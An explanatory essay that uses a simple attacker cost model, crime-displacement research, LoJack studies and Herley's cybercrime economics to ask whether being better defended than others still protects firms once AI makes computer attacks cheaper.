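# Whether being safer than others still protects when AI makes attacks cheap

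## How being harder to attack than others protects a target

Relative security is the protection a target has because other available targets are easier, or more rewarding, to attack. A house with a good lock has it on a street of unlocked houses, and so does a company whose network takes a month to break into when its competitors' networks take a day. Much ordinary security depends on it, because few households or firms can afford defences that would stop a determined expert, and most never face one. Relative security works only while attackers have to choose among targets, so this dependence matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do much of the work of a computer break-in.

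Security professionals usually explain the idea with a joke about two campers who see a hungry bear. One starts putting on running shoes. His friend tells him that nobody can outrun a bear, and he answers that he only has to outrun his friend. O'Toole (2011), in *Modern Fable*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found an early form of the line in a 1906 book. According to a columnist for SecurityWeek, a trade publication, people in the business take the joke to mean that a company doesn't need perfect security as long as its security is better than the next company's. The columnist used to tell the story too, but now thinks its lesson is wrong.

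The joke depends mainly on the bear not chasing the second man once it has caught the first, as a father who liked telling it explains in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Meaning Behind The Proverb “I Don’t Have to Outrun The Bear”*. The bear must also not care which man it eats. FAIR Institute's *There's More Than One Bear*, a blog post from a body that promotes numerical methods for cyber risk, disputes the comparison with companies on both points. Companies face many attackers, and some attackers want one company in particular, however well it is defended.

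### Relative and absolute security

The security writer Bruce Schneier sorted attackers along similar lines in his essay *Lessons from the Sony Hack* (Schneier on Security, December 2014). Some are opportunists, like the people who broke into the American retailer Home Depot that year. They wanted a large database of credit-card numbers, and any big retailer would have served. Schneier argues that they would have moved on to an easier target if Home Depot had defended itself better. The attackers who emptied the computers of the film studio Sony Pictures wanted Sony in particular. (The FBI blamed North Korea, whose ruler was mocked in a forthcoming Sony film.) To stop attackers like these, a company needs defences that can beat their skill. Having better defences than other studios does not help, because the attackers will not switch to another target.

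The other kind of protection, absolute security, comes from the target's own defences and would remain if every other target vanished. Schneier thinks that a sufficiently skilled, well-funded and motivated attacker can get into any network, so even absolute security is always a matter of degree and holds against some attackers but not others.

### A model of the attacker's choice

Most real targets have some of each kind, and it is easy to mistake one for the other, because from the inside both look like a quiet year. A simple model separates them. It has four quantities:

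- **p**, the chance of success: the probability that one attempt against a given target succeeds. It depends on the target's defences and on the attacker's skill.
- **G**, the gain: what the attacker expects to earn from a success, or how much he values it if he is not after money.
- **c**, the cost per attempt: everything the attacker spends on one attempt, including labour, tools and the risk of arrest.
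- **K**, the capacity: the number of targets the attacker can handle in a given period.

An attempt brings in p × G on average and costs c. The attacker therefore tries a target only if

p × G > c, or equivalently p > c / G,

and only if the target ranks among the K best on his list, where "best" means the highest expected profit, p × G − c. The value c / G is the profit threshold. Below it, an attempt loses money on average.

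Both conditions have a basis in cybercrime research. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley (2014) bases a larger theory of target selection on the profit condition. The attacker's gain must be averaged over failures as well as successes, and the costs must include finding victims and turning a break-in into money. Herley also argues that attackers' capacity is limited. Even if there were two million cybercriminals for two billion internet users, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users could not each have a persistent attacker of their own.

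The capacity limit protects a target because K others rank above it on the attacker's list, so its safety depends on what those others do. The profit threshold protects a target if its own p and G make attacking it unprofitable, regardless of other targets. This protection still depends on the attacker's costs, so if c falls, a firm can become profitable to attack without changing anything itself.

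### One thousand firms

Suppose an attacker can make up to 50 attempts a year against 1,000 firms. Each attempt costs $10,000 and a success is worth $100,000, so an attempt is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above 10%. That chance is 20% at 999 of the firms and 5% at the other, which has better defences.

An attempt on an ordinary firm brings in $20,000 on average, for a profit of $10,000. The attacker picks 50 of these firms, breaks into about ten, and makes about $500,000 in profit that year. The other 949 ordinary firms would have been just as profitable to attack, and he leaves them alone only because he has run out of time. Each ordinary firm has roughly a 5% chance of being targeted, and each attempt has a 20% chance of working, so about 1 in 100 suffers a break-in that year. Most of their managers could conclude from that year that their defences were adequate.

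The careful firm is protected in two ways. Attacking it would cost $10,000 and bring in only $5,000, and 999 other firms are more attractive targets anyway. Changing the firm's own defences and its neighbours' separately, with the same attacker, can show which protection keeps it safe.

| Careful firm's p | Other firms | Expected profit from attacking the careful firm | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
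| 5% | 999 at 20% | −$5,000 | Leaves it alone: unprofitable, and last on the list |
| 5% | None | −$5,000 | Leaves it alone: unprofitable |
| 15% | 999 at 20% | $5,000 | Leaves it alone: last on the list |
| 15% | 999 at 12% | $5,000 | Attacks it: top of the list |

At 15% the firm has only relative security. It is the best defended of the thousand, but an attempt on it would still succeed about one time in seven. A company's rank among its peers therefore gives very little information about how well its defences work, and the FAIR Institute post also criticises ranking companies this way. In the last row, the firm's yearly chance of a break-in rose from zero to 15% because its neighbours improved, through no fault of its own.

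The table also assumes that the attacker can see which firms are careful. Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2006), in *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions*, worked out the economics with and without this assumption. They separate the "direct effect" of security measures, by which more attacks fail, from the "behavioral effect", by which attackers turn to weaker systems instead. The behavioural effect appears when attackers can tell targets apart and have alternatives to switch to. In the example, an attacker who could not tell the firms apart would choose 50 of the 1,000 at random each year. The careful firm would then face a 5% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that the attempt worked, or one break-in every 400 years, against one every 100 for an ordinary firm. That reduction is the direct effect. If the attacker could see the firm's defences, the behavioural effect would remove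 the remaining risk too.

Nizovtsev and Cremonini conclude that firms which ignore the behavioural effect will spend too little on security or spend it in the wrong places, and that well-protected firms have reason to advertise their security while weak ones have reason to hide theirs. A later paper, *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009), treats such advertising as a form of deterrence. It deters attacks only on the firm that advertises, since the attacker in the example still makes his 50 attempts, all of them on other firms. Criminologists call this shift displacement and have studied whether real offenders move on so smoothly.

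An attacker with a grudge fits the same model with a different G. Suppose someone values damage to the careful firm at $10 million and damage to any other firm at nothing. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is then worth $500,000 to him. The threshold for this firm drops to a 0.1% chance of success, and he prefers it as a target whatever other firms do, because he gains nothing from attacking them. Sony is in this position, where only a very low p helps.

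### Attacks on everyone and attacks on someone

So far each attempt has had a cost, but for some attacks adding one more target costs almost nothing. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people it reaches. Mass phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into giving up a password, is scalable, and so are worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In the model, a scalable attack has a tiny c and an enormous K, so a target's rank doesn't protect it. A spammer writes to every recipient rather than only the most gullible fifty, and each recipient's safety depends on that recipient's own p. Herley therefore holds that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks.

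A targeted attack needs separate effort for each target: research on the victim, a message written for one employee, hours of searching through an unfamiliar network. The total effort rises in proportion to the number of targets, so the attacker has to choose among them. The bear story is about attacks like these, and Herley says most known types of attack are of this kind. Many crimes combine mass and targeted attacks. In an advance-fee fraud, a stranger emails millions of people offering a share of a fortune, then manipulates the few who answer, slowly and by hand.

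Ransomware, a major worry for businesses today, comes in both forms. The US government's *StopRansomware Guide* (2023) defines it strictly as malicious software that encrypts the files on a device so that the owner cannot use them, after which the criminals demand money for the key. Many gangs now also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, which the guide calls double extortion, and some skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. In common use, the word covers all of these. WannaCry, a 2017 worm, was ransomware at its most scalable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that it spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the attackers received only about $250,000 in ransom. G, the amount the attacker gets, can therefore be a tiny fraction of what the victims lose.

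### What cheaper attacks would mean

People discussing AI and security often claim that AI "collapses" attackers' costs. In the model, this claim covers several quantities, which need not change together.

AI would save labour, which would lower the cost per attempt, c, and with it the profit threshold c / G. Murphy and Stone expect the risk of arrest, which is also part of c, to fall too, because investigators identify attackers partly by human traces such as reused code and working hours, which software running around the clock would not leave. But c would not fall to zero. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the most powerful AI capabilities need a lot of computing power. It concludes that defenders may be unable to afford such models across everything they own, while an attacker can still afford to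 use one against a small part of it.

Capacity, K, would rise for two reasons. First, an attacker who can have an AI system run a break-in can run many at once. Murphy and Stone argue that before AI there were always far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, and that the supply of trained people limited the number of attacks, partly because well-paid software jobs drew away those with the right skills. Second, there would be more attackers. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that computers have been separating the ability to do damage from the skill it once took, and that AI is widening the gap quickly. Only the total capacity matters to a firm, whether one attacker handles fifty targets or fifty attackers handle one each.

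The chance of success, p, might also rise, most plainly at firms that are slow to install security updates, because AI shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and a working attack on it. The case for a rise in p is less clear than for the other two, since defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Even G could rise. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers used to rely on generic ways of making money, such as ransomware, because studying each victim cost too much. An AI agent could read each victim's documents and work out what is most valuable there. Attackers could then tailor each attack like a targeted one at closer to the cost of a scalable one.

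In one of the first attempts to quantify such changes, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack scenarios and estimated how AI alters the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the harm done. The number of attackers times the attempts per attacker corresponds roughly to K, and the probability of success is p. (Harm, as with WannaCry, is not G.) They estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The estimates came from a panel of nine experts for one scenario and from language models playing the part of experts for the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The absence of a dominant factor still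 matters for the careful firm, because a rise in K reduces only the protection it gets from its rank, while a fall in c or a rise in p reduces the protection it would have had alone.

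## Where crime goes when some targets are made harder

If displacement were as complete among real offenders as for the attacker in the example above, most private security would only change who the victims are. Critics have long raised this objection to crime prevention schemes, and researchers have tested it for more than thirty years.

### Why a blocked offender may not move

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed the forms crime displacement can take. A burglar who finds new locks on a street may come back at a different hour, try another district, pick another house, change his method of entry, or take up a different crime. Later researchers added a case in which one offender replaces another, as when police arrest a drug dealer and a rival takes over his customers.

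Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke, who treat offenders as people making rough choices with limited information, argued in 1987 that crimes are not interchangeable because they differ in features such as the skill required, the likely cash and the risk of meeting the victim. An offender who can no longer commit one crime moves to another only if its features suit him about as well. Otherwise he offends less or stops.

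Some evidence suggests that offenders who are blocked from one crime do not always turn to another. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, and only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes a similar result in Sweden. New identification checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes they thought the fraudsters might turn to.

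Offenders who do move to other areas tend not to go far, because they know the areas around their homes and workplaces, and an unfamiliar district means more effort and more risk.

Crime can even fall among unprotected neighbours. Clarke and David Weisburd called this "diffusion of benefits" in 1994 and gave two explanations. Offenders may not know where the new measures stop, so they avoid a wider area than they need to. Or the remaining easy targets may be too scattered to be worth searching for.

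### What the evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime (with locks, lighting or cameras, for example) instead of the offender. Many evaluators had looked for several forms of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's breakdown covers 572 of the observations:

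| Where crime might have moved | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion were nearly tied overall, but diffusion was the more common of the two only in the observations about place. In the other 300, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. Evaluators found offenders switching targets, the form of displacement the bear joke describes, in a third of the cases where they looked for it.

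These percentages are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each evaluation's evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. The percentages also show how often crime moved and not how much of it did. For the amount, Guerette and Bowers turned to 13 studies with suitable data and used a measure called the weighted displacement quotient:

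(R₂/N₂ − R₁/N₁) ÷ (T₂/N₂ − T₁/N₁)

T is the number of crimes in the protected area, R the number in the ring around it and N the number in a comparison area with no scheme, each counted before (1) and after (2) the scheme. If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 110 in the ring and stay at 100 in the comparison area, the quotient is 0.1 ÷ −0.4, or −0.25. This means that a quarter of the burglaries prevented in the protected area moved to the ring. A quotient of −1 would mean that all of them had moved, and a positive one means diffusion. On average across the 13 studies, less crime moved than was prevented, so the schemes still reduced crime overall.

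Policing studies point the same way. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies of measures such as extra patrols and crackdowns in small areas, and found that diffusion was more likely than displacement. These studies could have missed offenders who moved beyond the surrounding streets that the evaluators watched. Researchers later gathered 43 studies of schemes in larger areas and pooled 20 of them. Crime fell significantly where the schemes ran, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

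So making some targets harder can prevent some crime instead of moving all of it elsewhere. Evaluators can still miss displacement, though, when offenders leave for another jurisdiction or take up crimes that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting. Researchers also cannot see which places an offender regards as alternatives, so they may look for the missing crime in the wrong one. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, make this criticism and try to avoid the problem by studying bank robbery in Italy, where the alternative targets are easy to list. They had data on the location, robberies and security measures of bank branches across the country from 2000 to 2009, when a branch faced about a 7% chance of an attempted robbery each year.

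Hiring a guard lowered a branch's chance of a robbery by 35% to 40%. More than half of the robberies this deterred moved to nearby branches without guards, and none moved to nearby branches with them. This is far more displacement than most of the earlier studies suggest, but it is what one would expect from Cornish and Clarke's argument. A bank robber wants cash, and a similar bank a few streets away offers the same reward for the same skills. The most professional computer crimes look more like bank robbery than casual shoplifting in this respect.

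### Hidden protection

A robber can see a uniformed guard at the door, but some protection is hidden. The standard example is LoJack, a small radio transmitter concealed in a car, which police switch on remotely to track the car after its owner reports it stolen. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have LoJack, so it doesn't make them less likely to choose a car that has it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) point out that any fall in car theft due to LoJack must therefore benefit car owners in general.

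After the LoJack car-tracking device arrived, car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Ayres and Levitt's work. Other causes may have contributed to these declines. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, against about 60% of stolen cars overall, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles, the signals also led them to 53 "chop shops", where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. Thieves could not avoid the equipped cars, so stealing any car became riskier.

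The buyer of a LoJack received less than 10% of the total benefit. The rest went to other car owners, including those who had not bought one. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the benefit to society of one more device in a high-crime area was fifteen times its cost, and concluded that the market would supply far too few.

From 2001, Ford installed LoJack for free in selected new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. The transmitter was still hard to find, but thieves now knew which models had one. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records to track thefts by model and state from 1999 to 2004. Thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, so roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts moved. The paper compares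 each group of cars with its own past, because thieves changing targets might have affected any other comparison group. The estimate therefore depends on the paper having accounted for other trends in each state.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift in thefts to other models, even in the states with the protected Fords. Thieves apparently wanted parts for particular cars and found it easier to steal in another state than to switch models.

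### What a precaution is worth to its owner and to society

A visible lock can be worth more to its owner than to society, while a hidden tracker can be worth much less to its owner than to society. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how one potential victim's incentives can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, analyzed the problem in more detail by separating three effects of a precaution. It may send the thief to another house (the diversion effect). It may reduce what he takes if he gets in (the theft reduction effect). And if everyone adopts it, theft becomes less profitable, so thieves steal less often (the deterrence effect).

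| Whose interest | Diversion | Theft reduction | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, hidden precaution | No | Yes | No |
| One owner, visible precaution | Yes | Yes | No |
| All owners acting together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Society, thieves included | No | No | Yes |

An owner deciding alone how much to protect a house considers whether thieves will go elsewhere, but not whether they will steal less overall, because protecting one house makes no difference to the total. Owners deciding together consider the total and ignore diversion, because they cannot divert thieves to one another.

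Shavell treats stolen goods as a transfer, since the thief has what the owner lost, and counts as waste only what owners spend on precautions and the effort thieves put into stealing. In his model, thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft is worth as much as the goods it brings in. The social benefit of preventing a $1,000 theft is therefore the roughly $1,000 worth of effort it saves.

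In symbols, let x be what each owner spends, s(x) the loss if a thief gets in, and q the chance that one does. An owner with hidden precautions spends until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected loss:

−q · s′(x) = 1

If the precautions are visible, an extra dollar also lowers the owner's own chance of a theft while the neighbours' spending stays the same. Writing that change as q₁, which is negative, the condition becomes

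−q · s′(x) − q₁ · s(x) = 1

For society the right amount is the one at which

−q′(x) · s(x) = 1

where q′(x) is the change in everyone's risk when everyone spends a dollar more. Nothing makes these amounts equal. Shavell proves that owners buy less hidden protection than they would agree on as a group, which fits LoJack. They can buy either too much or too little visible protection.

The thousand firms from the earlier example can show both outcomes. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $1 million, and a firm can spend $5,000 a year to visibly cut the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 15%. The first firm to do so drops off his list. Its yearly chance of a break-in falls from 1% to zero, which is worth $10,000 to it, but the attacker still breaks into ten firms. Once all thousand have paid, he has no easier firm to prefer. His fifty attempts are still profitable and now succeed about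 seven and a half times, so each firm has paid $5,000 for a reduction in risk worth $2,500. None can stop paying, because a firm that went back to 20% would be first on his list. If the same money had cut the chance of success below 10%, every attempt would have lost money on average, the attacks would have stopped, and each firm would have received $10,000 of protection for $5,000.

Maheshri and Mastrobuoni found a similar trap among the Italian banks. When a bank hires a guard, robbers shift towards unguarded branches, which then have more reason to hire guards too. Similar banks can all end up with guards or all without, and either outcome may be the wrong one for society. Their simulations suggest that guards cost society more than they save in most of Italy, but that requiring them might be worthwhile in some dense cities. A tax on guards might not solve the problem, since the banks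 need to make the same choice.

*“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that moving a crime can itself be useful. The same offence hurts some people far more than others, and the article argues that those it would hurt most tend to protect themselves most. Displacement would then move crime towards people who can bear it better. But precautions also depend on money. A rich household can buy an alarm to protect things it would hardly miss, while a poor one goes without.

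Shavell's treatment of theft as a transfer also fits some computer crimes badly. The victims of WannaCry lost thousands of times what the attackers received, and nobody gained the difference. For crimes like that, a defence that limits the damage benefits society as well as its owner, so the third row of the table is a better guide than the fourth.

### Crime without distance

Much of the reassuring evidence on displacement depends on geography, because the offenders knew certain districts and found it tiring or dangerous to leave them. For someone breaking into computer networks, a company in another country may be no harder to reach than one in the next street. Familiar software is probably the closest equivalent to a familiar neighbourhood. An attacker who has learned to break into one maker's remote-access product can try the same method on every company that uses it, much as the Mexican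 thieves kept stealing the same Ford models but moved to other states. If one company replaces the product, the attacker can move on to the others without learning anything new.

Professional online extortionists are also the type of offender who tends to switch targets. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide, displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, know of alternatives, and have opportunities close by. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for a new target than casual offenders or those acting out of emotion. These extortionists have the motive and the skills, and they rarely run out of other companies to try.

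Online defences are partly visible. Anyone can scan the internet to learn which machines respond and, for many of them, which software and version they run. A scan will not reveal whether staff watch the network at night or keep backups where an intruder cannot reach them. If Shavell's reasoning holds here, firms will favour protection that a scan can detect, because it sends attackers elsewhere, and will buy too little of the rest. Yet good backups would help other firms most if they became common. Like LoJack, they would lower the return on attacking anyone, since an attacker could not tell in advance who had them.

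Displacement has been measured directly less often online than for burglary, and the main online studies concern law enforcement, not firms' own defences. In *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, Png, Wang and Wang adapted a method that financial economists use to measure how share prices respond to news, and used it to measure how attacks changed around the time of government enforcement. They found little evidence that enforcement reduced attacks within the same country, but American enforcement substantially increased attacks originating in other countries. Attacks also rose with American unemployment, which suggests that many attackers were after money. Because attackers can route traffic through machines abroad, the increase in attacks from other countries could have come from other people or from the same people hiding their location better.

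Two later studies looked at the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty under which countries cooperate against computer crime. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the treaty reduced attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang then studied the victims of denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic so that legitimate users cannot reach it. Their data covered 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), attacks fell by an average of 11.8% in countries that enforced the treaty, and by up to 68.7% in those that enforced it in full. Attacks rose in countries that did not enforce it, which the researchers attribute to displacement.

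Attackers seem to have considered the legal risk, including whether a victim's government could help trace them across a border. Countries that joined the treaty but opted out of parts of it saw no decline in attacks, and one of the opt-outs that mattered concerned preserving computer data for foreign investigators. Hui and colleagues concluded that enforcement by only some countries would have an ambiguous overall effect at best.

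These results support displacement online, but they do not show how much of it a company causes by improving its defences. In the model's terms, enforcement raises the risk of arrest, and so the cost per attempt, for every target in a country at once. A firm that improves its defences lowers the chance of success at one target, and an attacker may not notice until he tries. The attacks in the data also date from before 2009 and involved flooding servers, which is different from breaking into them.

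Some attackers do give up. Britain's National Crime Agency ran online advertisements warning people who might be tempted by denial-of-service attacks, and Collier and colleagues found a clear and lasting fall in attacks afterwards. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS‐attacks* cites their result and describes seven similar campaigns that the Dutch police coordinated in six European countries. Such advertisements are meant for beginners, who have little invested in the crime. A professional who already has the tools and needs the income is more likely to respond to a warning or a well-defended company by choosing another target.

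## Why attackers left most easy targets alone

An attacker who gives up on one well-defended company seems to have an enormous choice of easier victims. Herley asks in the summary of *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" Two billion people were using the internet around 2011, and most neglected basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) collects some of the evidence. The security company Webroot found that 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, and that 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. According to another company, 80% of users in 2009 were running the browser add-on Flash without its latest security updates. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account in a given year below 5%.

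Traditional computer security teaching makes it hard to explain why attackers left most easy targets alone. It holds that an intruder will use any means available, so the defender has to block every possible attack. This is sound advice against a determined personal enemy. Applied to everyone, it implies that a user who blocks every attack but one is no better off than a user who blocks none, and that criminals should be constantly robbing careless people.

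*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that attackers left most easy targets alone because there are few attackers, they must make a profit on average, and only scalable attacks reach everyone. Scalable attacks are also at a disadvantage because an email that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals too.

Other methods require work on each victim, such as finding out where someone went to school in order to answer a security question, or standing close enough to read a screen. Criminals who use them can't tell in advance which victims would be worth the work.

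### Finding victims worth the effort

Suppose a method works on some people and not on others. A person is a good target if an attempt would succeed and earn more than it cost, and d is the share of good targets in the population. Let T be the success rate the attacker needs, which is at least the earlier model's profit threshold, c / G. If a success earns 20 times what an attempt costs, at least one attempt in 20 has to succeed.

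When d is above T, the attacker can attack people at random and still make money. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) works out this case. If 1% of people are good targets, each success has to bring in 100 times the cost of an attempt for him to break even. For most methods good targets are much rarer than that, so he needs signs that someone is a better prospect, such as an address, an occupation or an employer. These signs will sometimes mislead him, so he will pass over some good targets and waste effort on people who were never going to pay. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of good targets he attacks, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else he attacks.

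In a population of N people, he then makes d · tp · N successful attempts and (1 − d) · fp · N failed ones. To reach his required success rate he needs

d · tp / (d · tp + (1 − d) · fp) ≥ T

and when d and T are both small, this is very nearly

tp / fp ≥ T / d

The signs an attacker uses to pick targets must be about T/d times as common among good targets as among other people, where d is the share of people who are good targets and T is the share of his attacks that must succeed. In one of Herley's examples, 1 person in 10,000 is a good target and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, so the signs must be about 500 times as common. A city of a million people would contain 100 good targets. If the signs led the attacker to 50 of them, he could attack only about 950 of the other 999,900 residents, fewer than one in a thousand, and still meet the required success rate.

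Even with decades of data, doctors do not come close to this. Mammograms catch about 94% of cancers and give false positives for 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5 between the two rates. The ratio for diagnosing appendicitis before surgery is about 8.

An attacker who cannot sort people this well can still make money by attacking only the best prospects, but he misses almost all the good targets. In Herley's other example, 1 person in 100,000 is a good target and the attacker needs 1 success in 10 attempts, so the required ratio is 10,000. With Herley's illustrative sorting method, the attacker can reach that ratio only by attacking fewer than 1% of the good targets. A country of 200 million people would have 2,000 good targets, and fewer than 20 of them would ever face an attempt.

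The 2012 paper shows how quickly this effect grows. The table below assumes an attacker who follows the most profitable strategy and nets 20 times the cost of an attempt from each success. Given one good target and one other person, he rates the good target higher 95% of the time.

| Share of good targets | Good targets among 10 million people | Share of them he attacks | Number he attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
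| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 68% | About 68,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.6% | Fewer than 1 |

Each tenfold fall in the share of good targets cuts the number of victims much more than tenfold, and the last fall cuts it about a hundredfold. Herley suggests that defenders could exploit this by planting fake targets, such as realistic online bank accounts that only waste the attacker's time.

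Better signs of a good target would help the attacker, but he can learn them only from many victims, and he can't find many victims until he knows the signs. He may run out of money first. Someone who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has about a 60% chance of spending $10,000 without a success, and he then can't tell whether he was unlucky or chose a hopeless method.

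All this is a mathematical model of one attacker, and nobody has measured d for a real attack. Some criminal behaviour fits it. On a website that collects advance-fee fraud emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, long after the story had become a joke. Herley thinks the absurdity helps the fraudsters. A more believable story would bring in more replies, many of them from people who would correspond for hours but see through it before sending any money. A ridiculous one puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible. This is a conjecture about the fraudsters' reasons, though it explains why they don't name another country.

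The model also implies that a population can be full of weaknesses and still fairly safe, as long as the weaknesses differ. Suppose there are 10,000 methods of attack, each of which works on a different 1 in 10,000 people. Everyone is then a good target for some method. But if attackers were somewhat worse at judging prospects than in the table, the most profitable strategy for each method would lead them to attack fewer than 1% of these targets.

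### Everyone's effort and the weakest link

Florêncio and Herley explain the same safety from the defenders' side. Security people often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, and this is true for a user who has a personal enemy. The enemy can compare every way of attacking that one person and choose the best, so a single careless habit may be enough. A mass attacker chooses one method and uses it on a crowd. He looks for the method k with the highest value of

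(1 − s) · [p₁(k) · G₁ + p₂(k) · G₂ + … + p_N(k) · G_N] − C(k)

Here pᵢ(k) is the chance that the method works on person i, Gᵢ is what the attacker would earn from that person, C(k) is the cost of the whole campaign, and s is the chance that a bank or another service stops the theft after the victim has been fooled. Each person's precautions slightly reduce the attacker's expected total earnings. His decision therefore depends on everyone's combined effort, and one person's weakest link hardly affects it.

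Attacking people who use their dog's name as a bank password can earn very little, even though they look like easy targets. Suppose that 1% of people use such a password, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. Florêncio and Herley made these figures up, but they are not outlandish. An attacker would get into one account for every million people he tried. Other criminals would probably have the same idea, and if a hundred of them tried it, they would all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account held $100, each attacker's expected return would be a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

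Careless people are safer when few others are careless in the same way. If everyone except one person switched to strong passwords, guessing common passwords would stop being profitable, and the person who still used "abcdefg" would be safer than before. Relative security works in the other direction, protecting careful people because others are careless.

Careless people benefit from others' caution only as long as attackers have to attack people to find out who is careless. This protection also doesn't cover anyone an attacker has singled out. Florêncio and Herley leave out of their analysis attackers who know their victims, act out of anger or for fame, or want one particular person's property.

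### The targeted attacker's disadvantage

A criminal who does some work for each victim also has to compete with criminals who don't. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares the two using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money.

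The extra work does make each attempt more likely to succeed. In one experiment, ordinary phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. But an attacker who succeeds 4.5 times as often and reaches almost a million times fewer people still gets far fewer victims. Mass attackers also sell so many stolen accounts that an ordinary one becomes worth less over time, while an hour of the targeted attacker's work costs the same as before.

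To make up the difference, the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average. A small number of people must hold most of the value, and an outsider must be able to tell who they are. Most ordinary users aren't worth enough, so nobody spends an hour on them, however weak their defences. Many companies meet both conditions, because some have thousands of times the revenue of others and their size is easy to look up.

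### Turning access into money

Getting into an account is often easier than getting money out of it. American law limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund everything. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues from this guarantee that emptying an account must be hard. If a password were enough to send money away untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could move his savings to a second account of his own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to offer the guarantee then, so they must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

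Thieves get around this by using money mules, people who agree to receive and pass on payments, often believing they have found a real job working from home. Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief $8,100 through a service such as Western Union, a transfer that can't be reversed. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, and the thief's $8,100 has come from the mule.

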